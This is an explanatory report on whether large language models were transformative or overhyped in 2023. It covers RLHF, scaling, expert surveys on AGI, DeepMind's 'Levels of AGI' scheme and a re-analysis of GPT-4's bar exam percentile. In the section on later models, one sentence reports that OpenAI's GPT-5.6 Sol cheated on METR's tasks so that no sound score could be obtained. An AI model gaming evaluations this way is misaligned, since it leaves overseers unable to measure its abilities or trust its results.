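# Transformative or overhyped: expert opinion on large language models in 2023

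## What happened in 2023 and what the experts disagreed about

On 30 November 2022, the San Francisco company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that replies to written questions and requests in fluent prose. It runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Over the following year, some AI researchers, linguists, economists and commentators thought it was the most important technology in decades, while others thought it was a polished version of something laboratories already had. Many held both opinions because they were talking about different aspects of it.

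### How a chatbot of 2023 was made

Developers first pretrained the model on an enormous body of text, cut into tokens that are each a word or part of a word. Given a stretch of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every possible next one. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token slightly more probable. After many repetitions, the model is good at continuing text. To write, it repeatedly predicts the next token, picks a likely one and adds it to the text. Researchers call a model that writes this way autoregressive. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the company's flagship model that year in these terms, but OpenAI did not disclose its size, its hardware or the make-up of its training data.

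A model that only continues text may respond to a question with more questions, since many web pages list one question after another. To turn such a model into an assistant, developers tuned it on human preferences, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI (2022) described the steps when it launched ChatGPT. Human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. Trainers also ranked alternative replies to the same message, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a separate "reward model" to predict how highly people would rank a reply. The chatbot then generated replies, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the chatbot to produce more replies like those that scored well. OpenAI repeated this process several times.

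RLHF seems to have changed how GPT-4 behaved more than what it knew. On the multiple-choice exam questions OpenAI tested, the model did about as well before RLHF as after it.

Scaling means improving a model by increasing its size, its training data and the computation used to train it. By 2023 developers could forecast one result of scaling rather well, namely the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. OpenAI fitted a curve to small models:

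L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the amount of computation, b is negative, so the loss L falls as C grows, and c is a floor that L cannot go below however large C gets. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with a thousandth of its computation or less. But people cannot infer from a falling loss which skills a model will gain, and OpenAI conceded that some abilities remained hard to predict.

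Researchers score and compare models' skills using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A common one in 2023 was MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. GPT-3.5, from the series behind the original ChatGPT, answered 70.0% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4 answered 86.4%.

Language models also hallucinate, meaning that they present false statements as fact. OpenAI admitted at launch that ChatGPT sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect" answers, and explained why the fault was hard to remove. Reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check replies against, only a model of what people like. Training the chatbot to be more cautious made it decline questions it could have answered. Training it to imitate people's sample answers caused a subtler problem, because the ideal answer depends on what the model has learned, while the sample answer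 reflects what the trainer knows. For example, if a trainer writes down the birth date of an obscure poet and the model's pretraining data lacked that date, the model learns to produce dates confidently without having the information.

### From ChatGPT to the end of 2023

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, free of charge |
| 6 February 2023 | Google announces a rival chatbot, Bard |
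| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI introduces GPT-4, which accepts images as well as text; Anthropic, another AI company, introduces its chatbot Claude |
| Late March 2023 | An open letter asks AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs |
| 30 March 2023 | AutoGPT appears, a free program that tries to break a goal into smaller tasks and carry them out |
| 30 May 2023 | Hundreds of AI experts and other public figures sign the Statement on AI Risk, which compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war |
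| 18 July 2023 | Meta and Microsoft introduce Llama 2, a model that outsiders can download |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs an executive order on AI safety |
| 6 December 2023 | Google introduces Gemini, its answer to GPT-4 |

ChatGPT attracted users faster than it attracted competitors. It had a million users within five days, according to Fortune (2023), and 57 million by the end of December 2022, according to figures from the investment bank UBS cited by the think tank ITIF (2023). UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users and about 13 million visitors a day in January 2023, Hu (2023) reported for Reuters in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*. TikTok had taken about nine months to reach 100 million users, and Instagram two and a half years. UBS based this outside estimate on an analytics firm's traffic data. By November 2023 ChatGPT had 100 million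 weekly users, a more demanding measure than monthly users, according to a TechCrunch report listed in IBKR Campus' *ChatGPT's One-Year Anniversary* (2023).

Numbers like these show that people were curious and that many came back. They don't establish whether the technology was any good, and they are even weaker evidence of how it would develop.

### Five questions in one

People who argued over whether large language models were transformative or overhyped were usually arguing about one of five things: whether the technique was new, whether the models understood anything, whether they led towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI system with roughly human-level ability across most intellectual tasks), whether they were reliable, and how much they would change the economy. Several of the most quoted people that year said yes to one of these and no to another, so sorting them into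 enthusiasts and sceptics is a mistake.

Some AI insiders played down ChatGPT's novelty. Jan Leike, who worked on it at OpenAI, said that it was not fundamentally more capable than earlier models, and that programmers had been able to use the same basic models for almost a year. He said OpenAI had added a convenient chat window and brought the model closer to what people wanted. Popular Science's *Is ChatGPT groundbreaking?* (2023) reported that Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, called the underlying techniques "not particularly innovative". The history supports them to a fair degree. Google had introduced the transformer, the network design behind all these models, in 2017 and had built a chatbot called Meena by 2020. Its executives held Meena back because it fell short of their safety and fairness standards, according to the newsletter *How AI Kingpins Lost in Chatbots, Microsoft Cuts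 Ethics Squad* (2023).

Leike still seemed to think that AI systems far more capable than people might arrive fairly soon. In 2023 OpenAI gave Leike and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, a fifth of the computing power it had secured and a target of four years to learn how to align such systems. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, Leike added that RLHF, the method behind ChatGPT, would not be enough to align them.

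The debate about whether large language models understand began before ChatGPT was released. Mitchell and Krakauer (2023) surveyed it in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, and it was already "heated" when they submitted the paper in October 2022. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and teacher, thought the models do understand "to some extent", but granted that there is no agreed scientific test. As evidence, Ng's *Does AI Understand the World?* (2023) cites an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-style model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The activity inside the network appeared to represent the current position on the board, though the training data included no description of a board. This is good evidence that predicting sequences can produce a model of whatever generates them. Ng, rather than the experiment,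 extended this conclusion from Othello to the world that human text describes, and presented it as a conviction.

Yet Ng thought AGI was far off. In his *AGI Progress Report* (March 2023), he described the past year as one year of exciting progress on what might be a "50- or 100-year journey". In February 2026 he still expected AGI to take decades, according to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI*. These estimates depend heavily on his definition of AGI as a system that can perform any intellectual task a human can, including learning to drive. A system could outdo people at most office work and still not meet that definition.

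In *The Age of AI has Begun* (March 2023), Bill Gates ranked the new AI with the microprocessor, the personal computer, the internet and the mobile phone, and expected entire industries to reorganise around it. But he wrote that none of the recent breakthroughs had brought "strong" AI, or AGI, substantially closer. It might be a decade or a century away, since AI could neither control the physical world nor set its own goals. Gates co-founded Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, so his enthusiasm should be discounted somewhat. He also predicted that in less than two years developers would largely stop AI from inventing hotels and getting maths problems wrong.

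The sternest warning about reliability came from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Within two weeks of the launch, he wrote that ChatGPT was good enough at some things to give "a misleading impression of greatness", and that it was a mistake to rely on it for anything important. VentureBeat set this warning beside Altman's release-day promises of helpful assistants soon, later systems that do tasks, and eventually systems that discover new knowledge. The Decoder noted that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had always been OpenAI's stated goal. Making modest claims for the current product and vast ones for future systems can be seen as salesmanship, but the claims are also consistent with each other.

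In a New York Times column of 31 March 2023, syndicated in the Oman Observer as *AI may change everything, but probably not too quickly* (2023), the Nobel laureate economist Paul Krugman admitted he was shocked by how much chatbots sounded like people. He expected them or their descendants to take over a significant number of human tasks, but doubted that the economic effects would come quickly. He cited the economic historian Paul David's account of electrification. Electric motors were widely available in the 1890s, but factories were still tall, cramped buildings, because they had been designed around a basement steam engine that drove every machine through shafts and pulleys. The large gains came only after the First World War, once manufacturers saw that machines with their own motors could spread out across one wide floor. Krugman argued that computers followed a similar lag, and that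 ChatGPT and its successors were therefore probably "an economic story for the 2030s". According to Taylor (2023), in *Nobel laureate Paul Krugman dampens expectations over A.I. like ChatGPT*, Krugman thought that they should hardly alter economic projections even for the next decade.

Two precedents are weak evidence for a forecast, and Krugman called such predictions notoriously unreliable. In *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, Krugman (2026) is more confident that AI will last, calling it "certainly not a passing fad", but he still says nobody knows how it will affect the economy.

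### The camps

Experts still fell into loose camps. Some, including Gates, expected great benefits, with better medicine, schooling and office work within five to ten years. Others saw a great danger and feared that people would lose control of systems more capable than themselves. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder turned critic, had already warned in December 2022 that "We are not far from dangerously strong AI", as Fortune (2023) reported. Some researchers, of whom LeCun was the best known, wanted a different design because they doubted that predicting text could ever lead to human-level intelligence. Critics of present harms, such as the linguist Emily Bender, wanted attention on bias, misinformation and the treatment of workers, and thought that talk of future superintelligence distracted from these problems. Some economists, including Krugman, expected slow change because they thought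 firms would need years to work out how to use the technology.

Some people belonged to more than one camp. Altman promised enormous benefits and also warned that a bad outcome would mean "lights-out for all of us" (Bove, 2023, *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT, says the A.I. future is both...*).

### How the models changed afterwards

Most of these people were judging ChatGPT or GPT-4, and developers have since changed how language models work. In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a reasoning model, meaning a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems on a 2024 mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, compared with 12% for the company's earlier GPT-4o. Accuracy rose further when the model used more computation on each answer,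 which gave developers something new to scale. They also gave models tools such as a browser or a code editor and set them up as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, rates agents by the length of the software tasks they complete half the time, measured in the hours a person would need. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists about 4.9 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and about 17.4 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. The later figure has a wide range of uncertainty, and it drops to about three hours at a success rate of four in five. In June 2026 METR could not get a sound figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on the tasks. Estimates ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted the cheating.

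## How many experts saw GPT-4 as a step towards general intelligence

People who called chatbots overhyped sometimes meant that language models were not a route to AGI. Several groups tried to count how many experts agreed, but most of the counts are less informative than they look. None of the large surveys named GPT-4, and their questions and respondents differed.

### A scorecard of 22 prominent figures

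*The AI Apocalypse Scorecard*, published by the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in June 2023, summarised the beliefs of 22 leading AI figures and assigned each a yes, no or maybe. The magazine's staff drew on public statements in news articles, social media and books. According to The Decoder's *22 AI experts and their opinions on LLM to AGI*, the scorecard classified eight of the 22 as believing that large language models could lead to AGI, and four as believing that AGI could lead to doomsday.

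Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has long warned that AGI could wipe out humanity, took GPT-4 as a clear sign that AGI was imminent. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, at the other end of the range of opinion, said that the field was no closer to AGI than it had been 30 years earlier.

Journalists picked the 22 experts for their prominence and scored them on what they had said elsewhere, not on answers to a questionnaire. The magazine invited anyone it had misread to complain. Even if every score was right, eight out of 22 is a poor estimate of what AI researchers in general thought, because people with strong opinions are more likely to become famous for them. The other 14 were not necessarily sceptics, since "maybe" was one of the available scores.

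A yes could also mean very different things. Someone who expected AGI within two years and someone who thought language models might contribute to it in 2080 would both agree that these models "can lead to AGI". In *Will AI ever reach human-level intelligence?*, The Conversation asked five experts that question and all five said yes, but the word "ever" made it easier to agree because it set no time limit.

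The scorecard treats doom as a separate question from whether language models could lead to AGI, though people often conflated the two in 2023. Only four of the 22 experts got a yes on doom, so at least four of the eight who thought language models could lead to AGI did not.

### What language researchers thought before ChatGPT

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with language, in May and June 2022, about half a year before ChatGPT was released. The survey targeted the 6,323 people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. Of the 480 people who completed it, 327 were in the target group (about 5% of that group), and the published results cover only those 327.

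Respondents marked each statement "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" or "disagree". Michael and colleagues left out a neutral answer because they wanted people to take a side. Those who couldn't choose a side could say that the question was ill-posed, that they didn't know enough or that they preferred not to answer. The percentages exclude these people.

In the survey, 57% of respondents agreed that recent developments in large-scale modelling were "significant steps toward the development of AGI". A narrower majority, 51% to 49%, agreed that some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". This question was about what is possible in principle, so a respondent could agree and still think that no existing model understood anything. Agreement rose to 67% when the imagined model also had access to images and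 other kinds of data. GPT-4, which accepts images, is arguably closer to that description.

Far fewer respondents, 17%, agreed that scaling up existing techniques with whatever resources this century might provide would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP. Many therefore thought that large models were real progress towards AGI but that making them larger would not be enough, which makes these respondents hard to class as either believers or sceptics.

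Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to guess how others in the field would answer. On average, respondents guessed that 47% would agree with the scaling statement, but only 17% did, the widest gap in the survey. Outsiders who formed their impression from the same conference talk and social media posts probably judged support for scaling no more accurately.

The even split on understanding is less reliable than it looks because the survey over-represented Americans. They made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of the members of the field's main professional association, and 61% of respondents in the United States agreed with the statement, compared with 31% in Europe. With a proportionate share of Americans, the majority might well have disagreed, depending on what the missing Asian researchers thought. The survey also relied on Twitter for recruitment, and 37% of respondents had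 heard about it there.

Michael and colleagues deliberately left "AGI" and "understand" undefined, because any definition would have drawn objections from some respondents. Instead, they told respondents to answer according to how they thought the community should use the words. As a result, two people who both agreed with a statement may have interpreted it differently, and two who gave opposite answers may have had the same expectations about the machines.

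### What AI researchers expected in late 2023

For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, wrote a definition and asked experts when AI would meet it. It found working email addresses for 18,459 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. After a pilot study compared response rates with and without payment, AI Impacts offered everyone $50. The survey ran in October 2023, and 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%.

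The central question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts asked respondents to consider whether such machines would be feasible, to ignore whether anyone would adopt them, and to assume that no major disaster interrupted science.

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points. This gives F_i(t), the probability that person i would put on high-level machine intelligence being feasible by year t. They then averaged the curves of all N people who answered:

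F(t) = [F_1(t) + F_2(t) + … + F_N(t)] / N

The headline date is the year in which the averaged curve, F(t), reaches 50%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal version of the results by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives this date as 2047. The curve reaches 10% as early as 2027. This procedure doesn't require people to agree, and their individual curves were spread over a very wide range of years.

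In the 2022 survey the same calculation had given 2060. The date therefore moved 13 years closer in a little over a year, after moving only one year, from 2061 to 2060, between 2016 and 2022. The jump doesn't seem to come from a change in who was surveyed. AI Impacts recruited from just two venues in 2022, but the 2023 respondents who published at those venues held much the same opinions as the rest. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both appeared between the two surveys and are the obvious explanation. The timing alone can't prove that they caused the change, but it would be odd if they hadn't contributed.

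Small changes in wording moved the forecast date even more than a year of ChatGPT did. AI Impacts randomly split respondents into two halves and gave both the same definition. It asked one half how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half what the probability would be after fixed numbers of years. The first group's answers put the 50% point 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away.

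AI Impacts also asked a separate set of respondents when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, which it called full automation of labour. The 50% date was 2116, almost 70 years later than the date for tasks, even though occupations are made of tasks and a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the dates differ so much. They point out that people who got the occupation question had first been asked about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and had tried to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Perhaps automation seems harder when people think about particular jobs than when they think about "tasks".

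A journalist could have taken 2040, 2057 or 2116 from this one survey and reported it as the date when experts expected AI to match human workers. Grace and colleagues warn against treating the forecasts as a reliable guide, because their respondents were experts in AI and had no special skill at forecasting. Fewer than 8% said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive.

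The survey is much better evidence of how opinion changed than of when human-level AI will arrive. Grace and colleagues asked nearly identical questions in both years, so quirks of wording should largely cancel out, and the predicted dates for tasks and for occupations both moved closer. The survey also refutes any claim made in 2023 that AI experts agreed on a date for human-level AI. Both findings hold even if the experts are bad at forecasting. But thousands of guesses can't establish the date, because people who read the same news and share the same blind spots will tend to be wrong in the same direction.

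A survey respondent could expect high-level machine intelligence by 2040 and still think that a design quite different from a language model would get there first, so such forecasts are limited evidence of what experts thought about language models. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) addresses this question through interviews with AI safety researchers, conducted between March 2023 and February 2024. Many of them expected the first human-level AI to be a language model like GPT-4, probably larger, with some new tricks and added software that lets it act on its own. A smaller number thought that it would take substantial breakthroughs. But people who expect powerful AI soon have an unusually good reason to go into AI safety, so these interviews are weak evidence of what the rest of the field thought.

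### The claim that GPT-4 was already an early AGI

Some researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, suggested in a paper produced with OpenAI's help that GPT-4 was a nascent form of AGI. According to Wired's *What's AGI, and Why Are AI Experts Skeptical?* (2023), they based this on GPT-4 beating most people on standardised tests such as the bar exam, and on the wide range of things it could do, from simple drawings to complex code. They admitted that it could not do every human job and had no desires of its own.

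Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, thought the paper reported interesting phenomena but also made "some really over-the-top claims". Ringer worried that people who hear a system described as highly intelligent will trust it even when it is deeply flawed (*Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage*, Wired, 2023).

Others questioned what fluent writing proves. Allyson Ettinger, who studied language processing in humans and machines at the University of Chicago, said that a model can become very good at producing language just by having seen a lot of it. Ettinger said researchers were still studying how much reasoning or understanding is also involved. Noah Smith of the University of Washington objected to the word "intelligence", which he thought people were carrying over from humans to machines too easily.

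Wired also asked ChatGPT for ten six-letter words with "k" as the third letter. Four had it there, including "Bekind", which is not a word. When asked which words broke the rule, ChatGPT named three that obeyed it and missed two that didn't. In its corrected list, six of the ten words had "k" in the right place, including "Takoff", which is not a word either. When Wired repeated the test several times with GPT-4, the chatbot often apologised even for a perfect first list and then gave wrong answers.

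The first half of the test arguably targets a peculiar weakness. A language model reads tokens, which are often whole words, so it has no direct access to the letters inside them. This is no more a sign of stupidity than a person's inability to see infrared. The second half is harder to excuse, because the model retracted correct work, failing to recognize that it was right. An assistant that does this needs a great deal of checking, whatever its score on the bar exam.

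The Microsoft researchers and their critics agreed on most of the facts, including that GPT-4 could do a surprising range of things but not everything. They disagreed about whether it was fair to call such a system "AGI", even "early" AGI, and no authority could settle the question. Sara Hooker, who led the research lab Cohere for AI, thought it very unlikely that AGI would ever be a single event that people could tick off.

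### Performance and generality

There were many definitions of general intelligence. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* cites the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's 1970 prediction of machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and have a fight. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, proposed that a machine should be able to walk into a stranger's house and make coffee. Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, wanted it to hold down human jobs such as accountant or marriage counsellor, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested that it should be able to graduate from college. GPT-4 would have failed Wozniak's test because it had no body, but that does little to settle whether it was intelligent.

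In November 2023, *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper better known as "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), compared nine existing definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and proposed rating systems on two scales. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is how wide a range of tasks it can do at that standard. A chess program has very high performance and almost no generality, while a chatbot of 2023 had a lot of generality and uneven performance.

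Each system is compared with adults who have the relevant skill. For example, its English prose is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. To reach a level as a general system, it must perform at that level or better on *most* non-physical tasks, including ones such as learning a new skill.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems at this level | General systems at this level in 2023 |
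|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | Better than about 90% of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | Better than about 99% of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (the board game Go) | None |
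| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold (protein structures), Stockfish (chess) | None |

Morris and colleagues judged that the leading chatbots of September 2023 performed a few tasks at Level 2, such as writing short essays and simple programs. But they were at Level 1 for most tasks, including mathematics and anything that required factual accuracy, which made them "Emerging AGI". That is the lowest level for any AI system, though the name sounds like Microsoft's claim.

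Morris and colleagues also placed other people's definitions on their scale. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued that the best language models of 2023 were already AGIs, because they could discuss almost any topic and attempt a huge range of tasks. Their definition roughly matches Level 1. Several definitions that require the ordinary range of human cognitive skills, including one from DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, fit Level 2. Under OpenAI's charter, an AGI has to work largely on its own and do better than people at most of the work that has economic value, which fits Level 4. People who agreed about what a chatbot could do in 2023 could therefore still describe it as AGI, as one level short of AGI, or as three levels short.

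The scheme leaves a good deal to judgement. Morris and colleagues supplied no test for deciding what level a system has reached, called their own placements approximate, and did not specify how many tasks count as "most". They also settled two disputed questions by definition. They did not require an AGI to perform physical tasks, such as making coffee in Wozniak's test, and they defined AGI by what a system can do, not how it does it. On their account, Ettinger's question about reasoning and understanding is interesting but has no bearing on whether a system is an AGI. Someone who takes "intelligence" to mean understanding has no reason to accept this definition.

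Definitions explain only part of the disagreement. AI Impacts gave all its survey respondents the same definition of high-level machine intelligence, and their answers still varied widely. Yudkowsky expected machines to overtake people soon and Brooks did not, and they would disagree about this however "AGI" was defined.

### Later counts and forecasts

In later surveys, many researchers remained sceptical as the models improved. Between November 2024 and January 2025, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues collected complete answers from 303 researchers in fields from machine learning to neuroscience for *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025). About 71% disagreed that current systems based on language models were intelligent, and about 60% disagreed that future systems built on similar technology would be. Senior researchers were the most doubtful, at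 about 77%, while about 56% of students thought that current systems were intelligent.

The 71% does not show what respondents thought the systems could do. Højer and colleagues also asked which items on a list of living things and machines were intelligent, and language models ranked between ants and amoebas. An ant can't write an essay or a computer program, so respondents who chose the ant must have had something else in mind, perhaps adaptability or being alive. The question also left out the word "general", and 62% of respondents believed that no adequate test of intelligence exists.

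Only about a third of respondents listed understanding among the things that current systems lack. Højer and colleagues take this as a sign that opinion has moved since 2022, when it was evenly split. The inference is weak, because respondents were ticking items on a list, and those who left "understanding" unticked did not necessarily believe that current systems have it. On the same list, 47% did not tick "embodiment", although ChatGPT has no body.

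In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American society of AI researchers, published a report accompanied by a larger survey (AAAI, 2025). AAAI's outgoing president, Francesca Rossi, led the work, which covers 17 topics, according to AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025). The Decoder reported that 24 researchers wrote the report and 475 people answered the survey, about two-thirds of them academics and about half from North America. About 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve AGI, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

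This is the sceptics' most impressive figure, but its interpretation depends heavily on the word "scaling". A researcher who believed that GPT-4 was half of what AGI needs, and that one more invention would supply the other half, would have to answer "unlikely". Gizmodo's headline, *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI*, therefore claimed more than the answers support. It is also unclear what counted as a current approach in early 2025, when developers had just begun to train reasoning models. Some people would call these a new approach, and others would call them GPT-4 with extra training.

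The answer also depends on which experts are asked. Executives of AI companies were predicting AGI within a few years, while most of the academics in the AAAI survey doubted that existing methods would get there. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Fortune (2025) that businesses had made big investments "and they have to pay off". That is a good reason to discount what executives say, but it doesn't apply to Geoffrey Hinton or Yoshua Bengio, two of the most distinguished academics in the field, who were warning about the dangers of powerful AI at the same time. Academics have interests too, since few can afford to train the largest models and many have spent their careers on other methods. Højer and colleagues found that people who aim to build intelligent systems were more likely to call today's systems intelligent, which could be because optimists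 choose that work or because the work makes people optimistic.

Experts have continued to disagree about what counts as artificial general intelligence (AGI) as models have improved. Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that four scholars at UC San Diego, from philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science, concluded that current language models are already AGI by reasonable standards. In IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*, Anna Ivanova, a psychologist at Georgia Tech, described a panel on which one speaker thought AGI might never happen and another thought it already had. Some recent panels avoid the term by asking about consequences. In a study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, 272 researchers put the chance of a catastrophe from AI's dangerous capabilities at 12% by 2030, according to Axios'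 *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

Forecasters, as opposed to surveyed researchers, have mostly brought their dates for AGI forward. Grace and colleagues note that the median date on Metaculus, a website where people make and score predictions, moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published a scenario called "AI 2027". In it, AI able to replace the best human AI researchers arrives in 2027, and superintelligent AI follows by the end of that year.

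A scenario describes one way that events might go. This one came from a few people who work together, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be. It depends on AI greatly speeding up AI research. If the speed-up is smaller than they assume, or leads to less progress, events will happen later than the scenario predicts. It will be clear before 2047 whether they were right.

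## What GPT-4's bar exam score showed

GPT-4's bar exam score was the most quoted evidence in 2023 that a language model could do professional work. In March, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated version of the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. OpenAI put this at about the 90th percentile of test-takers, and GPT-3.5's score of 213 at about the 10th. Karen Sloan of Reuters reported that AI could now outperform most law graduates on the exam. Illinois Tech, the university of one of the researchers, went further in its press release *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*, describing complex legal tasks performed "on par with or better than humans".

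Hardly anyone disputed that GPT-4 had passed. Those who called the result overhyped thought either that OpenAI had compared the model with the wrong people or that an exam score was poor evidence that anyone could rely on it for legal work.

### The exam and the rest of OpenAI's table

*GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) reports GPT-4's results on a test that takes people 12 hours over two days. Two law professors and two employees of Casetext, a legal AI company, ran the test, so some of them had an interest in an impressive result. Half of the exam's marks are for 200 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 answered 75.7% of these correctly, compared with 68% for the average student, and beat the student average in five of the seven subjects. It did best in contracts (88%) and worst in civil procedure (61%), which people also find hardest.

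The other half is written and consists of six essays and two "performance tests", which ask for a piece of legal writing, such as a memo, based on a supplied file of documents and a small library of law. The researchers gave GPT-4 the parts of each question one at a time, with light rewording, and two of them marked the answers together. The answers averaged 4.2 out of 6 on both the essays and the performance tests, where 4 is generally a pass. The total score was 297, one point below OpenAI's figure. A score of 270 is enough to pass in most states that use the exam.

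GPT-4's results in OpenAI's full table of exams were much more uneven than the headlines suggested. In the selection below, the figures in brackets are percentiles, the share of human test-takers who did worse.

| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 298 of 400 (about 90th) | 213 of 400 (about 10th) |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 163 (about 88th) | 149 (about 40th) |
| GRE Verbal (graduate admission) | 169 of 170 (about 99th) | 154 of 170 (about 63rd) |
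| GRE Writing | 4 of 6 (about 54th) | 4 of 6 (about 54th) |
| AP English Literature (advanced high-school exam) | 2 of 5 (8th–22nd) | 2 of 5 (8th–22nd) |
| AMC 10 (high-school mathematics contest) | 30 of 150 (6th–12th) | 36 of 150 (10th–19th) |
| Codeforces rating (programming contests) | 392 (below 5th) | 260 (below 5th) |
| Leetcode, hard problems (programming) | 3 of 45 | 0 of 45 |

GPT-4 supposedly beat nine out of ten would-be lawyers on the bar exam, but it was among the worst entrants in a programming contest. On Leetcode, a site for practising programming, it solved 31 of 41 easy problems, 21 of 80 medium ones and almost none of the hard ones. Its Codeforces rating is a little harsh, because OpenAI simulated each of ten recent contests 100 times and the average includes a rating of zero for the roughly half of simulations in which GPT-4 solved nothing. In its best contest, its rating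 was about 1300.

GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5 on three exams that involve essays, yet it gained 80 percentile points on the bar exam, which is half writing. This was one reason Eric Martínez, a doctoral student at MIT, was suspicious of the bar exam score.

### Which people to compare GPT-4 with

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, first looked for the source of the 90th-percentile figure. OpenAI had cited official score distributions, but none of its references covers the bar exam, and the body that writes the exam publishes no percentiles. The best clue was in the draft of Katz and colleagues' paper, where a footnote mentioned a chart "from a recent exam administration". Illinois used to publish such charts for its own, very similar exam. On the chart for February 2019, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile.

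February is a poor month for comparison because law students usually sit the exam in July, and most people who sit it in February have already failed it. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, 426 people were repeating the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time. Repeaters score much lower. The median on the February chart is about 264, compared with about 282 in July, so the same score earns a much higher percentile in February. On a July chart, GPT-4's score falls to about the 68th percentile.

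Even in July, about 23% of candidates nationally are repeaters. Martínez wanted to compare GPT-4 only with people taking the exam for the first time, but nobody publishes their scores, so he estimated the distribution. He assumed that the scores follow a normal curve. Official data gave a mean of 143.8 for first-timers on the multiple-choice half. The examiners scale the written half to match, so he doubled this to get a mean of 287.6 for the whole exam. He then worked out the standard deviation, σ, from New York's pass mark and pass rate:

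σ = (x − μ) / z

Here x is the pass mark, μ is the mean, and z is the point on a standard normal curve below which the share who failed would lie. Martínez's results imply a σ of about 35 points, so GPT-4's 298 is about 0.3 standard deviations above the mean, or roughly the 62nd percentile.

Many people who take the exam never become lawyers, so Martínez also removed everyone below the usual pass mark of 270, about 31% of first-timers. GPT-4 beats 62% of first-timers, and half of those it beats failed the exam. Among those who passed, it beats

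(62 − 31) / (100 − 31) ≈ 45%

Martínez's results agree with this, though the 48th percentile in his abstract is his figure for a score of 300. Either way, GPT-4 did slightly worse than the typical person who passed.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers, Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July test-takers, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
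| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th–48th | 69th | 15th |

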